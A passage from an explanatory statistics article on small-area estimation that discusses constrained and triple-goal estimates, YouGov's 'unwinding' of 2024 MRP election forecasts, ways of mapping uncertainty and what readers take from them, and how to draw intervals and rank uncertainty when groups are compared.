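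If every area has the same sample size, this amounts to dividing the raw average's distance from the mean by roughly $\sqrt{1+\delta}$ instead of $1+\delta$, which corrects the overshoot but makes the estimates for individual areas less accurate. With two homes per county, the expected squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.29, still far below the 0.50 for the raw averages. Constrained estimates match only the mean and variance, so they can misrepresent a lopsided distribution, such as one where a few areas have very high disease rates.

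Shen and Louis introduced "triple-goal" estimates in 1998 to do reasonably well on individual values, ranks and the overall distribution at once. The analyst first pools the posterior draws from all areas to estimate the distribution of true values, then orders the areas by their average rank across the draws. Each area gets the percentile of the pooled distribution that matches its place in the order. With ten areas, the lowest gets the 5th percentile, the next gets the 15th, and so on up to the 95th.

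In the 2011 work's simulations, triple-goal estimates were among the best at measuring how unequal the areas were. Researchers still use them. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026), for example, builds them from 5,000 simulated values per site. But Lee (2026) points out in *The Geometry of Informativeness* that triple-goal estimates aren't best for every purpose, and that posterior means have the lowest expected squared error for individual sites. The triple-goal method also depends heavily on the model's assumption about how the true values are distributed.

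Neither correction removes Gelman and Price's artefact. The constrained method uses the same $\omega$ for every area, so the areas stay in the same order and the top tenth still contains the same well-sampled counties. Suppose half the radon counties have two measurements and half have 100. Stretching the estimates gives the right overall standard deviation, 0.7, but the standard deviation is 0.57 among the thinly sampled counties and 0.81 among the well-sampled ones, which had nearly the right spread before and now vary too much. Triple-goal estimates have a similar problem, because an area with little data has an average rank near the middle and so gets a middling value.

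The corrections suit a histogram or a statement about how much areas differ. They are less suitable for a resident looking up one town, because the town's figure can change when the analyst adds other towns to the list. They also do not make up for missing data. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) reports simulations in which the error in the constrained distribution fell steadily as each site's own data became more informative, under all five priors compared.

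### YouGov's "unwinding"

Election forecasters can't ignore the spread of a party's support across constituencies, because the number of seats it wins depends on it. Suppose a party falls from 40 to 20 per cent nationally. If it loses 20 points everywhere (a uniform swing), a constituency where it had 60 per cent falls to 40. If it loses half its vote everywhere (a proportional swing), the same constituency falls to 30, which may not be enough to hold it. Both proportional swing and shrinkage narrow the spread across constituencies.

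Before the 2024 British election, most MRP models showed the Conservatives losing votes roughly in proportion to their earlier strength. Fisher and Dibden (2024) report in *Breaking the swingometer* that uniform swing implied about 190 Conservative seats, while the MRP models averaged fewer than 100. Some estimates also looked odd where the party had been weakest. In the 37 constituencies where the Conservatives had won less than 15 per cent in 2019, the pollster Survation had their vote rising by 0.1 points on average, compared with a fall of 18 points across all constituencies (The Week in Polls, *MRP vs MRP*, 2024).

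Pollsters call this kind of flattening "attenuation". *PoSSUM* (2025), which estimates US state votes with a similar model, attributes it partly to pooling and partly to simple models that assume, for example, that age has the same effect on voting in every state. To counter this, it lets the effects of personal characteristics vary with the characteristics of the area.

YouGov instead adjusted the model's output, in a step it called unwinding. According to YouGov (2024), an algorithm uses past elections to estimate how widely each party's vote usually varies between constituencies, then refits the constituency shares in the posterior distribution to match that spread more closely. In the 37 weak constituencies, YouGov estimated that the Conservative vote would fall by 1.8 points. Unwinding may not explain the whole gap between the two pollsters, since their models differed in other ways.

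YouGov credited the step with helping it call Conservative seats such as Huntingdon and Broxbourne correctly, but its article doesn't give the unadjusted forecast. Focaldata (2024), a rival pollster that adopted the idea, published both versions of its final forecast, with 68 Conservative seats before the adjustment and 108 after it. The national vote shares were identical in both. The choice to unwind therefore moved the forecast by 40 seats, while Focaldata's own range for the Conservatives, 94 to 123, was only 29 seats wide. Among the ways it might be wrong, the firm listed first that the adjustment was too aggressive.

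Unwinding resembles constrained estimation but addresses a different problem. Louis's theorem concerns posterior means and holds even when the model is right. Focaldata counted its seats from 500 posterior draws, which would already have the correct spread if the model were right. A pollster who needs to widen the draws must therefore believe that the model is wrong. Unwinding also takes its target spread from earlier elections, whereas constrained estimation takes it from the model.

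Earlier elections may not be a good guide. YouGov wrote that the 2024 election had no historical precedent in Britain. Focaldata's *Bi_Focal #17* (2024) compared elections since the 1970s and found that losses tend to be uniform when small and become more proportional as they grow. It then recalculated other pollsters' forecasts with different swings, keeping their national vote shares fixed. Making YouGov's swing fully proportional cut the Conservatives' forecast from 140 seats to 96.

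Hanretty, who built Survation's model, defended the proportional swings in *Why is the MRP so variable*. He was replying to the polling analyst Peter Kellner, who had argued that the MRP models must be wrong because British swings have historically been uniform. According to The Week in Polls' summary, he argued that swings in voters' answers really are more proportional well before an election, and become more uniform as people start to think about tactical voting. On this view, unwinding an early forecast predicts how voters will change rather than correcting an error in measuring what they think now.

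In *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, Hanretty (2024) tested whether the model had flattened the results. He reweighted the respondents to match the true national vote shares and ran the model again. The flattening disappeared for the three parties with the most seats, which suggests that the sample had caused it. Hanretty concluded that unwinding hides problems in a sample by letting two errors partly cancel. But the model still underestimated the Greens and Reform UK in their strongest constituencies, which Hanretty attributed to its limited ability to identify where those parties were competitive.

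## How can a map show uncertainty, and what do readers take from it?

Stretching a set of estimates makes their spread on the map more realistic, but each area's single colour still doesn't show how far off its estimate might be. Cartographers can add that information in several ways.

To compare them, take a district where MRP puts support for a policy at 52 per cent, with a posterior standard deviation of 4 points. If the posterior distribution is roughly normal, the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 44 to 60. Readers mostly want to know whether the policy has majority support, and the probability that it does is

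$$\Pr(\theta > 50 \mid y) = \Phi\left(\frac{52-50}{4}\right) = \Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$$

The same district looks quite different from one display to the next:

| Display | What the reader sees for the district | What the reader loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain choropleth map | The colour for 50–55 per cent | All the uncertainty |
| Second map, of interval widths | The colour for 16 points | The estimate, without looking back at the first map |
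| Hatching over uncertain areas | The colour for 50–55, with or without hatching | How uncertain the estimate is, beyond a yes or no |
| Two-variable colour scale | The hue for 50–55, partly faded | Precision in reading either number |
| Value-suppressing palette | The colour for 50–60, partly faded | The difference between 52 and 59 |
| Exceedance-probability map | The colour for 69 per cent | Whether support is barely or far above 50 |
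| Twenty maps of posterior draws | Support above 50 on about 14 of them | A single best estimate |

### A second map, or marks on the first

The simplest way to show uncertainty is to add a separate map of it. SAE4Health, a University of Washington project on small-area health estimates, includes two such maps in *Uncertainty Maps*, both for contraceptive use among women aged 15 to 49 in Rwanda. One shows the width of each region's 95 per cent credible interval. The other shows the coefficient of variation, which is the posterior standard deviation as a percentage of the estimate. Darker colours mean more uncertainty on both. The project warns that estimates alone can suggest a definite ranking of regions that disappears once readers account for the uncertainty.

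Interval width and the coefficient of variation can rank the uncertainty of regional estimates differently. In SAE4Health's worked examples, two estimates both have a standard error of 5 points, so their intervals are equally wide. The estimate of 10 per cent has a coefficient of variation of 50 per cent, which the project would call a large uncertainty. The estimate of 50 per cent has a coefficient of variation of 10 per cent, which it would call reasonable.

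The coefficient also depends on which answer the mapmaker counts. If 10 per cent of women use contraception, 90 per cent don't, and the coefficient for the 90 per cent is only 5.6 per cent, although the data are the same. The choice of answer hardly matters for our district, where the coefficient is 7.7 per cent for supporters and 8.3 per cent for everyone else, but for rare outcomes interval width is safer.

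Two maps, one showing the estimates and the other their uncertainty, let readers recover both. Correll, Moritz and Heer (2018), in *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, object that a second map doubles the space needed, makes readers search for the same area on both maps, and is easy to ignore.

Mapmakers can also draw the uncertainty on top of the estimates. Penn State's *The Visualization of Uncertainty*, a page from a cartography course, shows diagonal hatching over the uncertain areas of a choropleth map. The colours underneath don't change, so readers can still match them to the legend. But the mapmaker has to choose a rule for what counts as uncertain. Our district would be hatched if the rule were an interval that includes 50, but not if it were a standard deviation above 5 points.

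Transparency can show degrees of uncertainty, with less certain areas more faded. This works badly if the palette runs from pale for low values to dark for high ones, because a faded area with an estimate of 52 can look like an unfaded one with an estimate of 45. Mapmakers can also blur an area's boundary or draw it at a coarser resolution. Penn State recommends a separate uncertainty map when the main map is too complex for an overlay.

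The course also includes a set of climate maps showing the average prediction of 37 models, the warmest fifth and the coolest fifth. An MRP analyst who copied this format would map the lower limits, the estimates and the upper limits, with our district at 44, 52 and 60. But the lower-limit map would show every area at its lower limit at once, which is very unlikely unless all the areas share the same error.

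### One colour for two quantities

A bivariate colour scale is a grid of colours in which hue typically represents the estimate and saturation represents the uncertainty. Eight classes of estimate and four of uncertainty therefore need 32 colours. Correll and colleagues quote a 1980 verdict that such maps are at best difficult to read and perhaps impossible.

The palette affects whether the estimate or its uncertainty dominates the map. *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics* uses simulated data to compare a palette that blends two colours with one that fades the colour of the estimate as uncertainty grows. The fading palette balances the two variables better.

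Correll and colleagues designed the value-suppressing palette to use fewer colours by merging neighbouring classes as uncertainty grows, so that well-measured areas still have many classes. In the code for one R version, *Variance suppressing uncertainty palette*, the number of classes doubles with each step of certainty, so four steps have 1, 2, 4 and 8 classes, for 15 colours in all.

Suppose the scale runs from 30 to 70 per cent. Areas with a standard deviation below 3 points get eight classes, each 5 points wide. Those between 3 and 6 get four classes, those between 6 and 9 get two, and the rest share one colour. Our district falls in the second group, so its colour means 50 to 60 per cent.

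Halving the classes keeps the boundary at 50 at every step except the last, so a district at 52 and a district at 48 get different colours, while districts at 51 and 59 get the same one. If all four have a standard deviation of 4 and their errors are independent, the probability that the district at 52 is really higher than the one at 48 is 76 per cent. For the districts at 59 and 51, it is 92 per cent. The palette therefore gives different colours to the pair whose order is less certain. A mapmaker who cares about majorities could shift the scale so that 50 falls in the middle of a class.

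Matthew Kay's *Supplemental material for How Much Value Should an Uncertainty Palette Suppress* includes palettes based on statistical shrinkage. MRP already pulls estimates for poorly measured areas towards the model's predictions, so such a palette would in effect shrink them twice.

Correll and colleagues tested their value-suppressing palette on 48 online participants over 2,112 trials, using two tasks. One was to find squares on a coloured grid with a given value and uncertainty. This was harder with continuous two-variable colours, because the two variables interfered with each other, and with side-by-side maps, because people had to search. The other task was to place ships on a grid where some squares were definitely safe and others might be dangerous. People using the value-suppressing palette took fewer risks than people using ordinary two-variable colours.

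Caution helps someone who can choose among many places and loses little by skipping the uncertain ones, but a health department looking for radon can't safely skip the counties it knows least about.

In *Taken By Surprise?*, Ndlovu, Shrestha and Harrison (2023) later tested the palette on maps of real US counties. They randomly assigned 300 people to one of three maps and asked them to pick the five best or five worst counties. The first was a plain choropleth map. The second showed "Surprise", a measure of how far a county's rate is from the rate expected for its population. The third combined the rate and Surprise in a value-suppressing palette. The data were vaccination and poverty rates, but the researchers labelled them as sales figures because people in a pilot had answered according to their political views on vaccines.

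The best map depended on the task. People using the value-suppressing palette did slightly better than the others at picking counties with high vaccination rates. The plain map was best for finding counties with low rates, and the maps differed much more on that task. All three maps worked about equally well for finding the worst counties in the poverty data. Some participants picked the best counties when asked for the worst, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of the sales story.

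Scoring people by the observed rates in the counties they chose can penalize good choices. Small counties tend to have the most extreme observed rates, so someone who sensibly avoids them may score worse. Surprise maps did lead people to more populous counties than the plain map did.

### Maps of exceedance probability

An exceedance-probability map colours each area by its exceedance probability (the share of posterior draws above the threshold) instead of its estimate. For our district, about 2,770 of 4,000 draws would be above 50.

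Such a map suits a decision that depends on a real threshold, such as a majority or a vaccination target. Suppose an agency wants to act wherever the true value exceeds the threshold, and missing such an area is twice as bad as acting needlessly. It should then act wherever the probability of exceeding the threshold is above one third, and readers can see those areas directly on the map.

Exceedance probabilities don't show how far above the threshold an area is likely to be. A district at 51 with a standard deviation of 2 and a district at 54 with a standard deviation of 8 also have exceedance probabilities of 69 per cent. A district at 50.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25 would be at 98 per cent, the darkest on the map, although its majority is tiny. The probability also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. For our district, it is 84 per cent at a threshold of 48 and 23 per cent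 at 55. Gelman and Price showed that which areas rank highest depends partly on how much data each has.

The most familiar exceedance probability is a candidate's chance of winning, where the threshold is half of the two-party vote. The US site FiveThirtyEight put a grid of maps at the top of its 2020 presidential forecast. Further down was a "ball-swarm" chart, in which each ball stood for one simulated election. The visualisation researcher Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog in 2021, called this a bold move compared with the site's earlier displays. But large text beside the maps still named the favourite, and readers could easily find the probability of winning.

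Hullman objected that that probability implies more precision than forecasters have and can make a race seem less close than it is. In our district, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between an 80 and an 81 per cent chance of winning corresponds to about 0.15 points of vote share, far less than any poll can measure. An increase of only 4 points in the estimated vote share, from 50 to 54 per cent, raises the chance of winning from 50 to 84 per cent.

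A map of separate state probabilities also does not show how the states' errors are related. If a candidate has a 69 per cent chance in each of two states, the chance of winning both is 48 per cent if the errors are independent and 69 per cent if they are identical, but the map's colours are the same in both cases.

### Showing the draws themselves

Maps of single posterior draws avoid the false patterns caused by uneven sample sizes and keep the relationships between areas. An analyst can print several side by side or animate them. In an animation, our district would be above 50 in about 69 of every 100 frames, and two districts with related errors would tend to change together.

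A pixel map shows the draws in one picture by dividing each area into small cells and colouring each cell by a different draw. A well-measured area looks almost uniform, while a poorly measured one looks speckled. If our district had 50 cells, about 35 would have colours for values above 50. Readers can still use the legend, but they may mistake the speckles for differences between neighbourhoods, and tiny areas have no room for cells. Readers also can't see the relationships between areas unless they can tell which cells came from the same draw.

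The best-known test of animated draws used charts rather than maps. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, recruited 288 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. The participants saw measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater. A third of them saw error bars, a third saw violin plots, whose width shows how common each value is, and a third saw an animation with a new draw every 0.4 seconds. Everyone answered questions about one, two and then three chemicals. The average errors were:

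| Question | Animated draws | Violin plots | Error bars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the average amount of A, when amounts vary widely? | 9.6 ppm | 4.2 ppm | 2.1 ppm |
| How often is A between two values, when amounts vary widely? | 17 points | 14 points | 13 points |
| How often is B larger than A? (range over four cases) | 9–13 points | 35–63 points | 38–60 points |
| How often is B larger than both A and C? | 14 points | 37 points | 36 points |

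Animation was worse for reading a single widely varying quantity but far better for comparing quantities. In one case, B was larger than A about three quarters of the time, but over half of the people shown error bars underestimated this frequency by about 50 percentage points, so they thought A was usually larger.

One of the four comparisons was unfair to the static charts because the two chemicals were strongly correlated, which neither the error bars nor the violin plots showed. Someone who read those charts perfectly and assumed independence would have answered 59 per cent instead of the correct 85, an error of 26 points. The average errors were 60 points or more, so the missing correlation explains less than half of their size.

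*HOPs, Skips, and Jumps to Silly Visualizations*, on the practitioner's site Perceptual Edge, dismissed the study as nonsense and its authors as naive about how people use charts in practice. The choice of question does matter, because asking how often B beats A favours a display that lets people count. The error bars also showed the spread of individual vials, not the uncertainty of an estimate. Still, comparing uncertain quantities is a large part of what people do with an MRP map.

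*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) supported the earlier result on a different task. Its two experiments compared animated bars and lines to error bars and static bundles of lines. Hullman co-authored both papers, so the second is not an independent replication.

Going from three quantities to a map of fifty states is a big step. Participants in the 2015 study watched a median of 89 frames per question, or about 36 seconds. Someone who counted perfectly over 89 frames would estimate our district's 69 per cent with a standard error of 5 points. Over 10 frames, the standard error would be 15 points. Nobody can count for fifty states at once. Hullman and colleagues mention an older test by Evans, in which a land-cover map flickered between all the data and only the most certain data. Users found the flickering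 helpful overall, though some found it annoying.

### Which maps stop readers seeing false patterns?

A map can show readers how uncertain an area's estimate is, and it can keep them from seeing a pattern that the data don't support. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, argue that nearly all experiments have tested the first of these, and that a display can do one well and the other poorly. They designed a test of the second, based on the plates that opticians use to check for colour blindness.

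Each plate had about 1,000 coloured circles, a fifth of which formed a digit. Every circle stood for an area with an estimate and an uncertainty. The researchers used five levels of average difference between the digit and its background, and five levels of standard deviation for each circle's value. They drew each of the 25 combinations as five kinds of map, making 125 plates, and asked 137 people which digit they saw, if any. Ideally, as the uncertainty grows, people should stop seeing the digit at about the same rate as a statistical test would stop detecting it.

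The digit didn't become harder to read as uncertainty rose on the plain map, which doesn't show uncertainty, or on the two-variable map. On the pixel map, each extra unit of standard deviation roughly halved the odds of reading the digit. A fifth map, which laid the draws over one another as transparent layers, did almost as well, although the mixed colours no longer matched the legend. Readability on the pixel and layered maps roughly followed the statistical tests, but both maps hid the digit too much when uncertainty was low and too little when it was high.

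The value-suppressing palette had the largest average effect, but mostly because plates at the highest uncertainty were a single colour, which hid large differences that a statistical test would have detected. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), a review, had already pointed out that such a palette can erase a real trend across a map. The mapmaker's choice of steps determines what the palette hides, so the mapmaker has to know in advance which pattern to suppress.

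The result is weaker evidence against two-variable maps than it seems, because every circle on a plate had the same standard deviation, so the colours had no differences in uncertainty to show. On most MRP maps, some areas are measured much better than others, and a two-variable scale might at least direct attention to the better-measured areas. The plates also had no legend, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would read an estimate from a pixel map. Mason and colleagues left out exceedance maps because these replace the estimate with another quantity. They left out animation largely because of the computing it required.

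### Accurate readings and good decisions

A reader who correctly puts our district's chance of a majority at 69 per cent may still decide badly, for example by treating the majority as safe. Hullman describes an online experiment, run with Alex Kale and Matt Kay, that measured both probability estimates and decisions. Participants played a game in which they could pay to improve their chances of winning a bonus. They saw the likely scores with and without the purchase, estimated the probability that it would improve their score, and decided whether to buy. The researchers compared each decision with the choice that would maximise expected winnings.

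People estimated probabilities most accurately with quantile dotplots, which are stacks of dots where each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. But when scores varied widely, they made the least biased decisions with plain intervals that had no mark for the average. Many participants said they had judged the effect by the distance between the centres of the two distributions, which ignores the distributions' spread.

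Removing the average takes away the reference point for that shortcut, which is one argument for leaving point estimates off a display. The Economist's forecast page for the 2021 German election showed shaded ranges of seats for each party at the top and left the point estimates for lower down. Hullman liked the design but knew of no other experiment on removing the point estimate from an interval, and in this experiment the average made little difference overall. Leaving out point estimates is harder on a choropleth map, because each area has to be coloured according to some value.

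### Does uncertainty put readers off?

Some mapmakers worry that showing uncertainty will confuse readers or make them distrust the map. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested the worry about distrust on 161 people in the United States. Each person rated six maps on twelve adjectives, such as "accurate" and "honest", using a seven-point scale. The maps had a circle on every state, sized by the state's value. For 79 of the participants, the circles were also blurred to show low, moderate or high uncertainty.

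Blurred circles lowered the odds of a higher trust rating by 63 per cent. Among people who saw them, the odds were 68 per cent lower for maps with mostly high uncertainty than for maps with mostly low uncertainty. Readers doubted the data more than they doubted the mapmaker, since the ratings for "error-free", "correct" and "accurate" fell most, while those for "fair" and "honest" didn't change significantly.

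The researchers describe low uncertainty as neutral for trust. They estimated that maps showing low uncertainty reduced the odds by 39 per cent compared with maps that showed no uncertainty, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.24). With about 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate fall.

A good display should lower readers' trust in uncertain data. We can't tell from this experiment whether trust fell by the right amount, because the researchers assigned the uncertainty levels at random and there was no correct level of trust to compare against.

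Other studies found no loss of trust, or even a gain. Srivastava and colleagues cite work by Joslyn and others in which weather forecasts with intervals led people to take better precautions and kept their trust, measured by whether they would use that kind of forecast again. Padilla and others found that trust in COVID-19 forecasts rose as a display included more models, then levelled off and eventually fell as the display became more cluttered. The thesis version of *Colour Blinded by the Noise* cites a 2023 study by Zhao and others in which showing uncertainty could improve trust.

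There is also some evidence of overload. In the county experiment, Ndlovu and colleagues found that some people used only one or two of the three quantities available, and some read dark green as high sales even when the colour showed something else. Animation seems to have been less of a burden than one might expect. In the seawater study, 13 per cent of people shown animated draws dropped out, compared with 14 per cent shown error bars and 9 per cent shown violin plots, and the time taken didn't differ significantly. But these people were paid to finish, and a newspaper reader annoyed by a flickering map can stop reading.

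## How should intervals be drawn when readers compare or rank groups?

Interval plots can show groups that cannot be mapped, such as age bands or education levels. They also usually work better than maps for up to about fifty places, because readers can judge positions along a shared scale more finely than shades of colour. But people who see a column of intervals soon start comparing and ranking the groups, and ordinary intervals suit neither task well.

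### What the plot should contain

The caption should state how the groups are ordered. Ordering by estimate makes the extremes easy to find, but it also presents a ranking that the data may not support. Ordering by an outside variable, such as a state's past vote, avoids this.

Sample sizes belong beside the names, because the bars alone don't reveal which MRP estimates rest on few or no respondents.

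The caption also has to include the interval's level. US Census Bureau tables of commuting times give 90 per cent margins of error, many researchers use 95 per cent intervals, and the Michigan COVID-19 plots had bands of one standard deviation on each side of the estimate. For an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these bars would be 4.9, 5.9 and 3 points long, respectively.

A single bar also encourages all-or-nothing readings. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (Helske, Helske and colleagues, 2020) describes how scientists tend to claim a significant difference when two intervals don't overlap, often ignoring how large the difference is. Drawing a thick inner line for the 50 per cent interval and a thin outer line for the 95 per cent interval at least shows that values near the ends are less likely. The inner line is about a third as long as the outer one,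 so a group at 52 per cent with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 55 would have an inner line from 51 to 53.

A reference line helps if it marks something readers care about, such as a majority or a target. The average of all the groups is a common choice but often a poor one, as Goldstein and Spiegelhalter argued in *League tables and their limitations* (1996). Suppose one group is at 52 per cent and another at 47, each plus or minus 3. Both intervals include the average of 49.5, even though the two groups may well differ from each other.

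With hundreds of areas, the number of possible comparisons becomes as impractical as the length of the plot. Britain's 650 constituencies make 210,925 pairs.

### Overlapping intervals can hide a difference

The intervals for those two groups run from 49 to 55 and from 44 to 50. They overlap, so many readers would conclude that the groups might be equal. But for both true values to be 49.5, the first estimate would have to be 2.5 points too high and the second 2.5 points too low. If the errors are independent, two such misses in opposite directions are much less likely than either alone. The margin for the difference is

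$$1.96\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard errors of the two estimates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Each standard error here is 3/1.96, or about 1.53. With no correlation, the difference is 5 plus or minus 4.2, which excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 5 plus or minus 3.0. With a correlation of −0.5, it is 5 plus or minus 5.2, and the groups might be equal after all. The plot looks the same in all three cases.

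Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019), in *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*, prove that if two groups' intervals don't overlap, the interval for their difference excludes zero. This is because the standard error of the difference, $\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}$, is never larger than the sum of the two groups' standard errors, $s_A+s_B$. But the interval for the difference can also exclude zero when the groups' intervals overlap. In 2011 the average journey to work took 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan. The two states' 90 per cent intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes.

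One popular remedy is to draw narrower intervals, at the 83.4 per cent level, so that two groups' intervals just touch when their difference is on the edge of significance at the 5 per cent level. *When (not) to trust the overlap in confidence intervals* warns that this rests on assumptions that most social science data don't meet. The 83.4 per cent level is right for independent estimates with equal standard errors. If one standard error is three times the other, the right level is about 88 per cent, and if two equally precise estimates have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 67 per cent. With many groups, there may be no single level that suits every pair. The software that Poirier and Armstrong (2025) describe in *VizTest* searches for the level at which overlap best matches the pairwise tests, including for multilevel models. Analysts who use such a level should say so, because readers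 will otherwise assume the bars are 95 per cent intervals.

### Differences from joint draws

MRP estimates usually have correlated errors, because the groups share coefficients. The posterior draws already account for this, so the analyst only has to subtract one group from the other within each draw:

| Draw | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.1 | 48.9 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 5.4 |
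| 3 | 52.4 | 46.0 | 6.4 |

With 4,000 draws, the middle 95 per cent of the values in the last column is the 95 per cent credible interval for the difference. For the groups at 52 and 47, the probability that A is higher is about 99 per cent if the errors are independent and 99.95 per cent if they have a correlation of 0.5. The subtraction has to use the same draw for both groups, because shuffling one column or fitting a separate model to each group would lose the correlation.

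How to display the differences depends on which ones readers need. Someone writing about Colorado needs 50 comparisons, and Wright and colleagues plot them as 50 intervals around a line at zero. They also describe "comparison intervals", which keep every state on the original scale. Colorado gets its ordinary interval, and each other state gets a bar sized so that checking whether it overlaps Colorado's interval is a correct test of the difference between them. Overlap between the other states' bars is not a correct test. If group A is the reference in our example, B's bar extends $4.2-3=1.2$ points either side of 47 and does not reach A's interval. The method assumes independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5 the bar's length would be zero, and with a higher one it would be negative, so an MRP analyst should plot the differences themselves.

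*When (not) to trust the overlap in confidence intervals* proposes comparing all pairs of groups at once in a triangular grid with one cell per pair. Fifty groups need 1,225 cells, about as many as a page can hold.

### Why ranks are less certain than values

A group's rank depends on every other group's true value as well as its own. When many groups have similar values, a small error in one group's estimate can move it past a dozen others.

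An analyst can measure the uncertainty in a group's rank by ranking all the groups within each posterior draw. A group may rank third in one draw and eleventh in the next, and the middle 95 per cent of its ranks across all draws is an interval for its true rank. The share of draws in which it ranks in the top five is the probability that it belongs there.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used this method in their warning about league tables, which British newspapers were then compiling for schools and hospitals. They ranked Scotland's health board areas by teenage conception rate in each of 5,000 draws. They could conclude only that one area was in the lowest quarter, two more were in the lower half and four were in the upper half. They also compared 17 New York heart surgeons, whose patients' adjusted death rates ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 per cent. Using direct estimates, they could confidently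 place only five surgeons in one half of the list. After partial pooling, only two could still be placed confidently.

They also analysed exam results at 325 English schools and colleges, adjusting for the pupils' earlier grades. They could not distinguish between the two institutions in about two thirds of the possible pairs. They thought people could use such a table to pick out a few institutions at the extremes for closer study, but not to judge any of them.

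Pooling made the surgeons' ranks less certain, even though it makes the estimates more accurate, because it pulls the estimates together faster than it narrows their intervals.

Ranking simulated values without pooling can make ranks look too certain. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) examined a common version that simulates new values around each group's estimate and ranks them. When all the groups are tied, the chance that the resulting interval contains a group's true rank falls towards zero as the number of groups grows, because the simulation adds new noise to estimates that noise has already spread apart. For normal estimates, this is equivalent to drawing from the posterior of a model with flat priors and no pooling. With a multilevel model, the estimated differences between groups would be small, and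 each group's interval would cover nearly every rank.

### Joint confidence regions for a whole ranking

A 95 per cent interval for a group's rank applies to that group alone, so in a table of fifty groups, some intervals will probably miss the true rank. *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations* (Klein, Wright and Wieczorek, 2020) gives a range of ranks for each group, with a chosen probability that all the ranges contain the true ranks at once.

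They first widen the intervals for the values until they can be, say, 90 per cent confident that every interval contains its true value. Then, for each group, they count the other groups' intervals that lie entirely below its own, $L$, and those that overlap it, $O$. The group's rank must then be between $L+1$ and $L+O+1$. In the commuting data, Alabama's average of 23.9 minutes has a widened interval of 23.5 to 24.3. Twenty states' intervals lie entirely below that and 12 overlap it, so Alabama, with an estimated rank of 27 out of 51, could be anywhere from 21st to 33rd, a span of 13 ranks from an interval less than a minute wide. Mississippi has the same estimate but twice the margin of error, so it could be anywhere from 17th to 36th.

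Ranks are least certain in the middle of the table, because the states' values are close together there. The interval for a state in the middle group overlaps those of 13 other states on average, compared with about four for a state in the group with the longest journeys. Maryland, which has the longest journeys of all, can only be 50th or 51st.

The method also works for credible intervals, provided they hold jointly. But it relies on overlap, so it has the problem described above. The intervals for the groups at 52 and 47 overlap, so the method would leave their order undetermined even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. Klein and colleagues caution against using their region to compare two particular states.

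Mogstad and colleagues start from the differences instead. To rank one place, they estimate its difference from every other place, with intervals that all hold at once. If an interval excludes zero, the other place must rank above or below the one being ranked. Otherwise, the order of the two is undecided. When all the estimates are equally precise, the resulting ranges of ranks are never wider than those of Klein and colleagues, and in simulations they were generally much narrower. The Census Bureau later published its own version, *A Joint Confidence Region for a Ranking Based on Differences* (2024), and the R package *csranks* (2024) implements several ways of computing such ranges.

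The applications show how much the answer depends on the data:

| Ranking | Group | Estimated rank | Possible ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journey times, 51 states (Klein and colleagues, 90%) | Alabama | 27 | 21–33 |
| PISA reading scores, 36 countries (Mogstad and colleagues, 95%) | Estonia | 1 | 1–6 |
| Same | Korea | 5 | 1–12 |
| Income mobility, 50 largest US commuting zones (same authors, 95%) | San Francisco | 1 | 1–4 |
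| Same, using only families who moved | Seattle | 1 | 1–44 |

PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds, with at least 5,000 pupils per country. Income mobility means how well children from poorer families do as adults. Comparing families who moved helps separate the effect of a place from the effect of who lives there, but leaves much less data. With estimates based on these families, none of the 50 zones could be ruled out of the top five.

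For all 741 commuting zones, an interval plot was no longer practical, so Mogstad and colleagues returned to maps. One map shows the best rank each zone could have, and another shows the worst. Readers can conclude that a zone ranks high if it looks good on both. A third map colours the zones that are certainly in the top or bottom half and leaves the rest grey. Most zones are grey, but there are coloured clusters of low mobility in the Southeast and high mobility in the Great Plains.

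Uncertain ranks can matter for policy. A housing experiment in the Seattle area helped poor families move to neighbourhoods with estimated mobility in roughly the top third. Mogstad and colleagues found that they could not rule any of the area's 397 neighbourhoods out of the true top third. Even without correcting for multiple tests, at most 30.2 per cent of the 78,606 pairs of neighbourhoods differed significantly.

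The selection can still be useful, because a group of places can be better on average even if nobody can say which of them are. Mogstad and colleagues' interval for how well such a selection works on average puts the chosen third 3.4 to 9.1 percentiles ahead of the rest in children's later income. Their interval for the particular neighbourhoods chosen runs from 3.0 percentiles behind to 9.1 ahead. They ranked the raw estimates, not the experimenters' pooled forecasts, which came without standard errors. Forecasts with good predictors might have separated the neighbourhoods better, though Mogstad and colleagues expected them to be similarly noisy.

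### Do many comparisons need a correction?

If fifty groups were truly identical, testing every pair at the 5 per cent level would produce about 61 apparent differences. The classical solution is to require stronger evidence for each difference. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Colorado and Michigan are 1.9 standard errors apart, which is enough to count as different at the 10 per cent level when only those two are compared. When Wright and colleagues compared Colorado with all 50 others, they required a gap of 3.1 standard errors, and Michigan no longer counted as different.

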